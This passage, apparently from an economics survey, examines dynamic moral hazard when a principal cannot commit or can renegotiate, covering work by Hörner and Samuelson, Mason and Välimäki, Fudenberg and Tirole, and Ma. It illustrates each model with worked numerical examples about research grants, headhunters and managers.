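Neither model has hidden effort that creates progress. The biochemist's samples become ready whatever he does, and his help to the other laboratory is visible and complete as soon as he gives it. Guo and Hörner extend their model to a borrower who can default on a loan, but the lender sees the default and can end the relationship. When the borrower's promised utility is so low that he would default, she stops lending until it recovers.

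A principal can still reward honest reports about progress through her future decisions. Green and Taylor's director does this when a biochemist admits that he has no compound, by giving him more funded time on probation and no cash. There too, she can make only a limited number of such promises.

Progress is also very persistent, because a compound is never lost once found. In the microscope example, the director can reward waiting with distant months at little loss to herself, since she knows how likely the biochemist is to need them by then. But a biochemist without a compound will have one later only if he searches. If he plans to divert the money instead, a distant month of funding is worth no more to him than a near one.

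A reward for admitting failure also weakens his reason to search. If he is only just willing to search and the director promises him another $10,000 of future funding for having found nothing, she must also make finding a compound worth $10,000 more to him, or he will stop looking. The owner of the microscope doesn't have this problem, because a generous promise to a biochemist whose samples are not ready does not delay them.

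She can also withhold the microscope in low months without losing anything she wants. A research funder who withholds money does lose something, because a biochemist who has not yet found a compound needs funding to find one.

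## Hörner and Samuelson: what changes when the principal cannot commit

Most of the contracts described so far sometimes require the principal to do something she would rather not, such as close a profitable firm or stop a search that is still worth funding. Two papers by Johannes Hörner and Larry Samuelson drop the assumption that she can commit to doing so. In both, she can still pay the agent for success, so this section starts with a grant under which she cannot pay for success.

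### A deadline that the director can ignore

In the one-stage project from the example without performance pay, with the same numbers (λ = 1, c = 1, Π = 10, φ = 0.5 and S = 4, in units of $100,000), the biochemist has no private progress because everyone sees the only breakthrough. If the director can commit, she sets a deadline of 25 months, the biochemist works throughout, and the grant is worth $787,500 to her.

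Now suppose she decides every day whether to keep funding him. After 25 months without a breakthrough, a second grant on the same terms would again be worth $787,500 to her. If the biochemist thinks each grant has a 50% chance of leading to another, he works from the first day only if the grants last no longer than 18 months. At 90%, the limit is about six months. If he is sure of renewal, he won't work from the first day however short the grants are.

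Without commitment, economists look for an equilibrium, in which each party's plan is the best reply to the other's at every moment, whatever has happened before. One equilibrium here is stationary, meaning that behaviour never changes while the project lasts. The biochemist works a fraction a of the time, and the director stops the project at a termination rate of σ. She is willing both to continue and to stop only if another day of funding brings in, on average, exactly what it costs:

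aλΠ = c, so a = c/(λΠ) = 0.1

He is willing both to work and to divert only if λ(S − U) = φ, which makes his continuation value U $350,000. An agent who always diverts expects φ/σ, so

σ = φ/U = 1/7 per year

The director doesn't care whether the project stops today, so she has no reason to depart from a plan to stop it at random. The project lasts about four years on average and succeeds 41% of the time. The biochemist still gets $350,000, the same as under the deadline, but the project is worth nothing to the director, so she bears the whole loss.

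This bad equilibrium can make the deadline credible. Suppose both parties understand that if she pays for even one day after the 25 months, the funding has become open-ended and he will work only a tenth of the time. Continuing would then be worth nothing to her, so she is willing to stop. He believes in the deadline and works, and she gets the full $787,500 without being able to commit.

This arrangement is vulnerable at the deadline. Stopping gives both parties nothing, while a new 25-month grant would give her $787,500 and him $350,000. Only their shared belief that a late payment leads to the bad equilibrium keeps them from starting again. If they can talk and agree to forget the past, the deadline will no longer hold. In this example, the lack of commitment can cost the director nothing or her entire payoff, depending on what the two expect of each other.

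The principal also doesn't benefit from being more reliable than she looks. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a government agency that may refuse to pay a supplier after delivery, when the supplier cannot see what penalty the agency would face for refusing. The paper finds that every agency then contracts on the terms that the agency with the mildest penalty could have offered.

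### When the agent can hide a success and keep the money

Hörner and Samuelson (2016), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard without Commitment*, study a principal who finances a project each period, choosing its scale and a payment plan that may depend on success. Only the agent sees the result, and he can conceal a success and keep the returns. His hidden action is therefore theft, as in Biais and coauthors' first model.

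Hörner and Samuelson remove commitment in two ways, which have very different effects. In the first, the principal keeps a promise only if doing so is in her interest at the time. An example simpler than their model shows why this may matter little.

Suppose a season at full scale costs an investor $100,000 and has an even chance of bringing in $400,000. If the entrepreneur hides the money, he can consume 40% of it, or $160,000. In a single season, the investor therefore has to pay him $160,000 if he reports a success. On average, she makes a profit of $20,000 and he receives $80,000.

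If they expect many seasons, she can group them in pairs and run the second season of each pair only if he reports a success in the first. The second season is worth $80,000 to him, so she needs to pay only $80,000 in cash for the first success. Ignoring discounting, she earns $70,000 from each pair of seasons instead of $40,000.

After a bad first season, she could gain $20,000 at once by breaking her promise and running the second season anyway. But the entrepreneur would then stop believing her promises and insist on cash for every success from then on, which would cost her an average of $30,000 on each later pair of seasons. She prefers to keep her word if a dollar next season is worth at least 63 cents to her today.

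The entrepreneur's threat is credible because the two would settle on cash for every success if each season were their last, so neither can gain by departing from it alone. Hörner and Samuelson show that when the players are patient enough, their model has equilibria with payoffs low enough to replace commitment. As in the biochemist's grant, the principal keeps her promises because she fears the consequences of breaking them.

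The second change is that the principal can choose a new scale in every period, without cost or delay. This affects the project far more than the first change. In the principal's favourite equilibrium, the contract eventually repeats the one-period arrangement, with the project at its maximum scale and the agent's entire reward in immediate payments.

The entrepreneur's promised value helps explain this. A smaller project again leaves him less to steal, so the investor can keep the project small while he has little promised value to lose. Here she can also restore it to full size as soon as he has more to lose.

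In Biais and coauthors' model, the principal can expand her firm only slowly, so a cut in its size can last for decades. When scale can recover freely, bad luck need not ruin the project, and the principal's unpaid promises to the agent can keep growing. Once he is entitled to the full project and to cash for every success, he loses only that period's payment when he fails. His entitlement no longer changes, so the arrangement is permanent.

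In the long run, therefore, the relationship is worth no more to the principal than a series of separate one-period deals, or $20,000 a season in the example. The promises benefit her earlier in the relationship. Guo and Hörner's model could end similarly, with the biochemist using the microscope forever. But a principal who cannot pay for success could not sustain the last phase of this contract, because an agent sure of full funding would have no reason to hand over what he earned.

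### When nobody knows whether the project can succeed

The biochemist's search never becomes less promising, but in many real projects, failure is a sign that success may be impossible. In *Incentives for Experimenting Agents*, Hörner and Samuelson (2009; final version 2013) study a principal who pays for an agent's experiments on such a project. The principal cannot observe the agent's actions or commit to future funding. The agent's only private information is about his own effort.

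That knowledge alone can make the agent's beliefs differ from the principal's. If he works for a year and fails, both become more pessimistic. If he secretly diverts the money instead, the principal sees no success and becomes just as pessimistic, but he knows that nobody has tried, so he is more optimistic than she thinks.

Suppose a project is feasible with probability 50%. If it is feasible, a year of honest work succeeds with probability 60%; otherwise the project never succeeds. Funding costs $100,000 a year, diverting the funds is worth $50,000 a year to the agent, and success is worth $2 million to the principal. The agent has no stake of his own, so the principal offers him a bonus each year. Neither discounts the future.

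The chance of success in the first year is 30%. If there is only one year, a bonus of $167,000 is just enough to make the agent work. If there is a second year, the first bonus has to be $342,000. After an honest failure, the chance of success in the second year is only 17%, so the second bonus must be $292,000. The second bonus raises the first for two reasons.

A success in the first year ends the project, so the agent loses the $50,000 he would expect to make in the second. The principal has to add $50,000 to the first bonus to make up for this. An agent who diverted the first year's money would start the second year with a 30% chance of success and a bonus designed for someone with a 17% chance. The second year would be worth $87,500 to him instead of $50,000. To deter him, the principal has to add another $125,000 to the first bonus.

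A third year makes the problem much worse.

| Years of funding the agent expects | First bonus | Second bonus | Third bonus | Principal's value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $167,000 | none | none | $450,000 |
| Two | $342,000 | $292,000 | none | $533,000 |
| Three | $704,000 | $654,000 | $604,000 | $389,000 |

The principal would like to promise to fund only two years. But after two failures, a third year is worth $16,000 to her, so she would fund it, though not a fourth, which would lose money. The agent foresees this and demands the larger bonuses from the beginning, so the third year costs the principal $143,000 before it starts.

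The more the agent can expect to earn after a failure, the more the principal must pay to make him work now. Hörner and Samuelson call this the dynamic agency cost. Bhaskar (2012), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation*, finds the same problem in a broad class of jobs whose difficulty is unknown, when contracts last one period. In his model, the agent dislikes risk and can leave. If secretly shirking makes the agent more pessimistic than the principal thinks he is, he can refuse her next offer, and if it makes him more optimistic, he can accept and profit. At least one possible result must leave him more optimistic, because his beliefs after the possible results must average to his prior belief.

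In long relationships, Bhaskar's principal may therefore prefer not to ask for effort until she knows more about the job. A firm may also move managers between plants, despite losing their local knowledge, because a manager who will soon leave gains less if the firm misjudges how hard the job is.

### Why the principal may delay funding

One remedy is to delay the agent's next grant. If both parties discount the future, a delay lowers the value of what he can expect after a failure, and so lowers today's bonus. Suppose that in the second year of the example the principal could postpone the third grant until everything it brought was worth half as much. She would save about $31,000 in expected pay for the second year and lose about $6,000 of the third year's value.

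In Hörner and Samuelson's model, the principal may deliberately delay funding. Since she cannot commit, she must be willing to carry out the delay when the time comes. The delay slows research that both sides think is worth doing, and she uses it only to keep the agent from expecting too much.

Delay occurs in Markov equilibria, where behaviour depends only on how promising the project currently looks, not on past promises. Hörner and Samuelson also find other equilibria that are better for the principal and sometimes for both parties. The efficient ones get as much experimentation as possible from the agent during an initial period, then switch to the worst continuation equilibrium. Samuelson adds in *Incentives for Experimenting Agents*, a talk on an earlier version of the paper, that such equilibria can reverse the qualitative features of the Markov one.

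Putting the effort first has two advantages. Effort is worth most at the beginning, when the project is most promising. The agent also has less to gain by failing now, because he expects little after the switch. The two-year plan in the table has much the same shape, but the principal cannot sustain it there, because a game of at most three years has no bad equilibrium to deter the parties from deviating. In a relationship without a fixed end, the switch serves the same purpose as a deadline.

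Early effort depends on the parties' ability to respond to what happened earlier. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) describes a model in which the principal pays the agent a share of the results and, if she can commit, front-loads the incentives. When she can contract only for the current period and nothing is left to learn about the problem's difficulty, the model has a Markov equilibrium in which she offers the same share every period.

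*The Financing of Innovation*, an earlier paper by Hege and Bergemann, compares investors who can see how an entrepreneur uses the money with investors who cannot. In both cases, funding stops inefficiently early. Over time, investors release money more slowly if they can see how it is used and faster if they cannot. Closer supervision saves them the rents they would otherwise leave to the entrepreneur, but it makes their inability to commit a bigger problem.

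If the principal can fully commit and the agent can pay in advance, the difficulty disappears. In the three-year plan, the agent expects to make $319,000. If he could pay that sum at the start, the principal would have $708,000, the first best. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) describes a similar contract, in which the principal sells the project to the agent and promises to buy back a success at prices fixed in advance. In their main model, the principal falls short of the first best only because the agent also knows his own ability before he signs.

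They point out that contract farming often works this way. A company sells seeds to a farmer and agrees to buy the crop at set prices. A biochemist with no money could not buy his project, and a principal who might later refuse to pay the agreed price would find no buyer.

### A completion fee that falls over time

The effect of the lack of commitment is easier to measure when the project's prospects are known. In *Dynamic Moral Hazard and Stopping*, Mason and Välimäki (2011) study an agent who gets a wage only when he completes the project. Completion is public, his effort is hidden, and the principal cannot fine him. They have in mind people such as headhunters and estate agents, who usually earn most or all of their fee when they fill the post or sell the house.

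The agent chooses how hard to work. If he works at intensity a, he completes the project at rate a, at a cost of c(a) a year. With a wage of w and a continuation value of W, he chooses the a at which

c′(a) = w − W

so a higher wage today makes him work harder, and the prospect of a high wage tomorrow makes him work less.

This gives the principal a reason to let the wage fall. Mason and Välimäki prove that, with full commitment, the wage, the agent's effort and his continuation value all decline over time if he is no more patient than the principal. If they are equally patient, all three approach zero. For some cost functions, his effort falls so fast that the project may never be finished. The principal never dismisses him, because the falling wage serves the same purpose as a deadline.

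Without commitment, the principal is tempted every day to offer a little more, since a bonus for that day alone would make the agent work harder without giving him a reason to wait. If he expects her to give in every day, he expects high wages in future and works less for any wage she offers now. Mason and Välimäki show that there is exactly one stationary equilibrium of this kind, and that no equilibrium is worse for the principal.

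Suppose a firm hires a headhunter to find a chief scientist who would be worth $1 million to it. Searching at intensity a costs the headhunter $100,000 × a² a year, and both parties discount the future at 10% a year. Solving Mason and Välimäki's equations with these numbers gives roughly the following results.

| What the firm can promise | Fee for filling the post | Firm's value | Headhunter's value |
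|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, worst equilibrium | $368,000, constant | $530,000 | $265,000 |
| One fee for the whole search | $140,000, constant | $638,000 | $82,000 |
| Nothing, best equilibrium | $197,000, falling to $40,000 in about ten years | $686,000 | $80,000 |
| Any schedule of fees | $195,000, falling towards zero | $687,000 | $78,000 |

In the worst equilibrium, the fee is $368,000, but the headhunter expects $265,000 from continuing to search, so filling the post today makes him $103,000 better off. Under full commitment, the opening fee is $195,000, about half as much, but filling the post makes him $117,000 better off, so he searches harder.

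The best equilibrium without commitment comes within about $1,500 of full commitment. Like the biochemist's deadline, it relies on fear. If the firm ever departs from the schedule, both sides expect the worst equilibrium from then on, which is worth $530,000 to the firm. Mason and Välimäki prove that the principal can keep to any schedule under which her value never falls below that level, provided the agent's effort is his best response to the schedule.

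Under full commitment, her value eventually falls below it, because the fee and the headhunter's effort both fade away. Without commitment, the fee therefore has to level off. In the example this happens after about ten years, when the fee has fallen to $40,000 and there is a 94% chance that the post is already filled. The lack of commitment makes so little difference here because it affects only a late stage that few searches reach.

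Once the fee has levelled off, the firm's value is $530,000 and the headhunter's is $15,000. If they went back to the first day's terms, the firm would have $686,000 and the headhunter $80,000, so both would gain, as the director and the biochemist would at their deadline.

The results hold even if a court cannot judge the quality of the work. If quality varies by chance and the agent cannot influence it, the principal pays the same wage for any completed project, but she does need to pay something on completion. The director cannot lower the biochemist's stake month by month, so she has to threaten to stop the funding altogether, which is cruder and harder to carry out.

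### Findings that the agent keeps to himself

In these models, the agent's private information concerns his own effort or a success he has hidden. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, a preprint by Hongcheng Li dated 31 October 2026, adds private news about the project, which is either good or bad. Success is public and can occur in either case, but it is more likely if the project is good. While working, the agent may also make a finding, such as a promising microscope reading, that proves the project is good. The agent bears the cost of working, and the principal pays bonuses for success. In the main model, she has full commitment.

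Suppose a period of work costs the agent $10,000. An agent who knows that the project is good succeeds half the time, so a bonus of $20,000 is enough. An agent without a finding is less hopeful and needs a larger bonus. In one of Li's examples, if the principal could see findings, she would offer a bonus of $36,800 in each of the first three periods and lower it to $20,000 as soon as a finding appeared.

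This contract fails when only the agent sees the finding. If he finds something in the first period and reports it, he earns nothing beyond his costs, but if he keeps quiet, he can work for two more periods at the higher bonus, which is worth about $12,600 to him.

Li proves that the principal can do no better than post one series of bonuses in advance and ignore reports. In the example, the bonuses are $35,700, $36,100 and $36,800, and then $20,000 for as long as the agent wants to continue. Only an agent with a finding continues after the third period, so the principal can tell whether the agent has one by whether he keeps working. The agent has no reason to hide what he knows, because his pay does not depend on what he says.

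The early bonuses can be lower than $36,800 because the agent now works partly for the chance of making a finding while several high bonuses are still to come. As fewer bonuses remain, this motive weakens, and the bonus has to rise.

Posting the bonuses works only if the principal sticks to them. If she resets the bonus each period, she offers $20,000 as soon as she learns of a finding. The agent therefore conceals a finding for as long as he expects a higher bonus by not reporting it. In another of Li's examples, an agent without a finding works for two periods, and the second bonus is about $31,000. An agent who makes a finding in the first period conceals it and gains about $5,000 on average. He also conceals it in every equilibrium in which the parties do not randomise.

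The biochemist on fixed pay has no bonus to protect, but his reports can still be unreliable if the director cannot commit. Once he reports a compound in the two-stage project, only the mouse trial remains, which is a one-stage project. If the director cannot make its 25-month deadline credible, the two may end up in the stationary equilibrium, where the rest of the project is worth $350,000 to the biochemist. He could get the same $350,000 without a compound by diverting money the whole time. A false claim is then worth as much to him as a true one, so he has no reason to look for a compound.

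## Ma: what changes when the contract can be renegotiated

In Hörner and Samuelson's models, the principal can go back on her word. An enforceable contract prevents this, but she and the agent can still agree to replace it. The economist Ching-to Albert Ma and several others have studied such renegotiation. In most of their models, effort is hidden, the agent dislikes risk, and his pay can depend on results. He privately knows his past effort, which matters because he and the principal may renegotiate after he has worked but before the results are known.

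### Why a bonus does not survive once the work is done

Suppose a manager develops a product this year and its sales become known next year. A wage of w thousand dollars gives him utility √w. Hard work lowers his utility by 1 and raises the product's chance of success from 40% to 80%. He takes the job only if he expects a utility of at least 2.

The agent works only if success raises his utility by at least 1/0.4, or 2.5. He accepts the job only if his pay gives him an average utility of 3, which covers his effort. The cheapest wages that meet both conditions are $12,250 after a success and $1,000 after a failure, and they cost the principal $10,000 on average. If she could see his effort, she would pay him a sure $9,000, which also gives him a utility of 3. The extra $1,000 compensates him for risk.

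Once the agent has done the work, making his wages risky no longer serves any purpose. Before the sales figures arrive, the principal can offer him slightly more than $9,000 for certain instead, and both gain. But if he foresees this offer, he will not work, because he will get the same wage either way. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, show that a principal who can make a new offer at this point cannot make it certain that the agent will work hard.

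### Working two times out of three

She can still get the manager to work with some probability. Suppose the contract lets him choose, after he has worked or idled, between a sure $4,000 and the risky wages. If he idled, both options give him a utility of 2, so he is willing to take the sure wage. If he worked, he prefers the risky wages, which give him 3, less 1 for his effort. He ends up with 2 either way, so he is willing to decide at random whether to work.

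The principal does not know whether the manager worked or idled, so insurance is expensive to offer. Suppose she raises the sure wage to $4,410. She can then narrow the risky wages to about $11,900 and $1,440 without tempting an idle manager to take them. The change costs her $410 if he idled and saves her $190 if he worked. For very small changes, the cost is twice the saving. She therefore leaves the contract alone as long as he is at most twice as likely to have worked as to have idled, so the highest possible chance of work is two thirds.

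In a working paper with the same title, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) derive the general limit. If x is the chance that the agent works, the contract survives only if

x/(1 − x) ≤ (p_H − p_L) Φ′(U) / ( p_H (1 − p_H) [Φ′(U_g) − Φ′(U_b)] )

Here p_H and p_L are the chances of success with and without work, and Φ(U) is the wage that gives utility U. The sure wage gives U, and the risky wages give U_g after a success and U_b after a failure. In the example, Φ′(U) is 2U and the right side is 0.4 × 4 / (0.16 × 5), which equals 2.

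If a success is worth $20,000 to the principal and a failure nothing, her profit is as follows.

| Arrangement | Chance that he works | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort observed | 100% | $7,000 |
| Effort hidden, no renegotiation | 100% | $6,000 |
| Effort hidden, renegotiation possible | 67% | $5,333 |
| A sure wage and no work | 0% | $4,000 |

The principal can raise the chance that the agent works by paying him more than he requires. If his expected utility is R above the minimum, the limit on that chance becomes (2 + R)/(3 + R). A richer agent minds the risk less, so she has less to gain by insuring him. In the example, she gains from overpaying him only if success is worth more than $135,000 to her. For some other utility functions, overpaying never helps.

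Few managers decide at random whether to work, and Fudenberg and Tirole show that the result does not require them to. If managers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and the principal cannot tell them apart, each makes a definite choice and the overall chance of work is almost the same as if they had chosen at random.

They suggest that the model may explain why many executives can choose how risky their pay is, for instance by converting a bonus into stock options. They call this evidence a casual impression, and the model does not explain why executives who leave usually forfeit their long-term rewards.

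### One action, several years of results

*Adverse Selection in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ma, 1991) studies an action that affects results over several periods when the contract can be renegotiated. The principal learns something about the agent's action from early results, but not everything. Ma finds that, under certain conditions, the principal chooses a contract under which the agent's action is random.

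A two-year version of the example, which is not Ma's model, shows why she might. The manager still works only once, before the launch, but the product now has a separate chance of success each year. He spends his pay as he receives it and must expect a total utility of 4. The two can renegotiate once, after the first year's results.

With full commitment, his pay depends on both years' results and costs the principal $12,750 on average, only $250 more than if his effort were observed. If renegotiation is possible and the principal is certain that he worked, she will replace any risk in his second-year pay with a guaranteed wage. Only the first year's result can then motivate him. She must pay him about $7,560 a year if the first year goes well and $2,250 a year if it does not. He works for certain, but the average cost rises to $13,000.

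Alternatively, she can keep the full-commitment wages, add the option of a sure wage for the second year, and accept that he works only five times out of six. She then puts the chance that he worked at 91% after a good first year and 62.5% after a bad one. Either way, she is too unsure that he worked to remove the second year's risk.

Suppose that work adds $5,200 to expected revenue over the two years.

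| Contract | Chance that he works | Principal's gain over asking for no work |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 100% | $450 |
| Renegotiation, pay based on the first year only | 100% | $200 |
| Renegotiation, pay based on both years | 83% | $276 |

The random action is better here because it spreads the incentive over two results. If work added more than about $5,700, she would lose too much from his occasional idleness and would prefer the contract under which he always works.

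When the manager works only some of the time, he alone knows whether the second year is likely to go well. If he always worked, the principal would know too. She is then like an insurer whose customers know their own health better than she does. She offers a menu of contracts, and the manager with better prospects takes less insurance. This is why Ma finds the standard features of adverse selection even though the two parties start out equally informed. Ma also interprets the manager's action as a choice of his own type.

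The biochemist who knows whether he has a compound is in a similar position, but what he knows also depends on luck. Even if the director is certain that he has worked all year, she cannot tell whether he found anything. Any new offer she makes during the project therefore goes to someone with private information, whether or not he randomises.

Salanie and Rey (1996) note that short-term contracts can govern a long relationship efficiently if nobody has private information when the contracts are signed. They point out that this condition rules out hidden actions that give the agent private information about the future, as the manager's and the biochemist's actions both do.

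### Who makes the new offer

The analysis changes if the agent makes the offer, a case Ma (1994) studies in *Renegotiation and Optimality in Agency Contracts*. Suppose the manager's one-year contract again lets him choose between the sure $4,000 and the risky wages, and after working he proposes a sure $9,000 instead. The principal has to decide what to infer from the proposal.

Ma restricts what the principal may believe when the manager proposes a new contract. If exactly one action is best for him under both the existing contract and the proposed one, she believes that he took it. Working and idling are equally good for him under the existing contract, but only idling is best under a sure $9,000, so she concludes that he idled. She refuses the proposal because an idle manager would cost her only $4,000 under the existing contract. Since he cannot get rid of the risk, he is willing to work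 with probability one, and she earns the same $6,000 as without renegotiation.

If she instead took the proposal as a sign that he had worked, she would accept a sure wage just below $10,000, and he would have no reason to work.

The sure $4,000 in the contract also matters. With only the risky wages, an idle manager would cost her $5,500 on average. He could idle and then propose a sure $5,500. She would be willing to accept, and his utility would be 2.35 instead of 2. *Renegotiation of Sales Contracts* (Matthews, 1995) allows only one pay scheme in the contract and gives the agent all the bargaining power when they renegotiate. With a restriction on beliefs, the outcome is still as efficient as hidden effort allows. In the example, the parties would have to start with a different pay scheme and replace it later.

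These results hold only if the agent makes every offer. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, proves that if the principal makes an offer in even one of several rounds, the outcome is the same as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. In that round she would insure any agent she was sure had worked. His restraint in earlier rounds therefore doesn't prove that he worked, because an agent who hadn't worked could also wait for her offer.

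The problem is worse if nobody knows which round is the last. A manager who chooses the risky wages shows that he has probably worked, so if the sales figures do not arrive that day, the principal wants to offer him insurance the next day. An idle manager therefore also has a reason to choose the risky wages. Wickelgren finds that this uncertainty lowers the highest possible chance that the manager works and makes any given chance of work more expensive for the principal to induce.

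Since the principal's problem comes from what she learns, she may prefer to learn less. Gretschko and Wambach, in *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, study a principal who can propose new terms any number of times, such as a seller whose customer privately knows how much he values quality. She would offer each type of customer a different contract if she could commit, but without commitment each of her best contracts attracts a range of types, so the customer's choice only partly reveals how much he values quality.

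### Private information that keeps changing

The manager's private information is fixed once he has acted, whereas *Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Persistent States* (Strulovici 2022) studies an agent who privately observes a constantly changing cash flow. Shocks fade gradually, so today's cash flow helps predict tomorrow's. The agent reports the cash flow and hands it over, and the principal pays him an income that protects him from some of the risk. The main model has no hidden effort.

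Strulovici tests whether a contract is renegotiation-proof by comparing different moments within it. Suppose that after a run of bad luck, the principal owes the agent less than at the start. With exponential utility, she could restart the original contract with every payment reduced by, say, $5,000 a year, and his incentives to be honest would not change. If a restarted contract worth the same to him would earn her more than the current one, she would propose the switch, and he would have no reason to refuse.

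A contract that survives all such comparisons must always earn the principal as much as an adjusted copy of the original. It therefore cannot include a punishment that harms both parties, such as closing a profitable firm.

A single number describes each of these contracts, the sensitivity of the agent's promised utility to his reports. It lies between zero and his coefficient of risk aversion. If it were higher, he would exaggerate his cash flow, because the extra promises would be worth more to him than the money he would have to hand over. The best sensitivity is higher when shocks last longer and lower when the parties are more patient. An agent who has misreported in the past wants to correct the error at once.

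Under full commitment, a contract with lasting private information usually has to track a second number, as in Williams's model with a hidden state. Allowing renegotiation simplifies the contract because it rules out most alternatives.

An earlier version, *Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Moral Hazard and Persistent Private Information* (Strulovici, 2011), adds hidden effort. In that model, the principal can be worse off when effort becomes easier for the agent. At any given sensitivity, he then works more and earns larger promises, which are expensive for her to keep. She responds by lowering the sensitivity, but this makes him more inclined to underreport his cash flow.

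In this model, an agent who exaggerates his report must back it with his own money. The biochemist can claim to have a compound without paying anything, and the director cannot adjust the biochemist's pay to keep him honest. Strulovici's contracts therefore do not apply to the grant.

### When renegotiation does no harm

Fudenberg and Tirole cite a 1990 result by Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom that gives conditions under which the possibility of renegotiation does no harm. Whenever the parties might renegotiate, each must know how the other values any new contract. The agent must also be able to save and borrow freely. The first condition fails for both the manager and the biochemist, because the value of a new contract to them depends on something only they know.

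*Optimal Project Management* applies similar reasoning to a project whose progress everyone can see. Progress X follows dX = a dt + σ dZ, where a is the agent's hidden effort. The project ends when X reaches a target or the principal gives up. The agent has exponential utility and can save and borrow freely.

Over each short interval, the principal can pay him

(ka²/2 + ηrβ²σ²/2) dt + β (dX − a dt), with β = ka

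The first term covers the cost of his effort, where k measures how fast that cost rises. The second compensates him for risk, where η is his risk aversion and r the interest rate. The last term rewards progress that exceeds expectations and penalises progress that falls short.

Suppose the target is six units of progress away, finishing is worth $687,500 to the principal, and she can recover $62,500 by abandoning the project. With money in units of $100,000, let k = σ = 1, r = 10% and η = 2.5. Hidden effort then has the same effect on the project's value to her as a 25% increase in the cost of effort. The formulas in *Optimal Project Management* give the following terms.

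| Where the project stands | Effort | Base pay per year | Reward per unit of unexpected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four units behind the start | none | none: she abandons it | none |
| At the start | 0.4 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Halfway to the target | 0.7 | $31,000 | $70,000 |
| Just short of the target | 1.0 | $62,500 | $100,000 |

Neither party has to promise anything about the future. The payments compensate the agent as he goes along, so he is always indifferent between staying and leaving. The principal owes him nothing from the past, and the terms are the ones she would choose if the project started today. She gives up when the project is four units behind because continuing is then worth no more to her than the $62,500. She would give up later if she could observe his effort, but she stops willingly, unlike a principal who has to enforce a deadline.

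The same holds if she can pay a fixed cost to drop a failing approach and try a new one. She does so when progress falls far enough, and she is indifferent between keeping the agent and replacing him. When only the agent sees setbacks, as in Feng and coauthors' model, she needs a cancellation lottery to make him report them honestly.

The principal can do without commitment only if the agent is able to pay her. If ordinary bad luck leaves first-year progress one unit below expectations, he owes her about $30,000. An agent with limited liability could not pay, and she would again need a threat such as termination. She also has to observe progress herself. If she relied on the agent's reports, she would pay him up to $100,000 for each unit he made up.

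### Renegotiating risk and renegotiating time

When an agent's pay depends on results, he and the principal are tempted to renegotiate the contract to reduce his risk. A fixed salary carries no risk for them to remove. The biochemist's stake in the project still depends on the outcome, but the director cannot buy it from him for a fixed sum. The rule against contingent payments therefore protects his incentive to work. Someone else could still weaken that incentive. For example, a university could give him a permanent post after he had finished his experiments but before the results were known.

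The biochemist and the director can renegotiate time instead, as they may do at the end of the one-stage grant if she cannot commit to its deadline. When the manager asks for a sure wage, the principal suspects that he idled and refuses, which protects the original contract. The director may also suspect that a biochemist who asks for more time has idled, but she still gains by extending the grant because his project is as promising as it was on the first day. If repeated failure were a sign that the project was hopeless, suspecting him of idling would make her even more willing to extend the grant, because the idea would still be untested.

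Private progress affects time in another way. Suppose the two-stage project with a stake of $400,000 has reached a deadline, and the director does not know whether the biochemist has a compound. She could offer him a choice between six more months for certain and a one-in-four chance of two more years.

| | Six months for certain | One-in-four chance of two years |
|---|---|---|
| Value to him if he has a compound | $157,000 | $86,000 |
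| Value to him if he has none | $39,000 | $60,000 |

If he has a compound, he needs only one more breakthrough and takes the six months. If he doesn't, he needs two, so a short extension is of little use and he takes the gamble. Like the manager's menu, this menu gets the agent to reveal what he knows, but here the agent with the better prospects chooses the safe option.

But the director must be able to commit to the odds. If the biochemist chooses the gamble, the director learns that he has no compound, but another two years of funding are worth about $450,000 to her, so she would rather grant them than draw lots. A biochemist with a compound who foresees this will also choose the gamble, since two certain years are worth $346,000 to him, and she then learns nothing from his choice.
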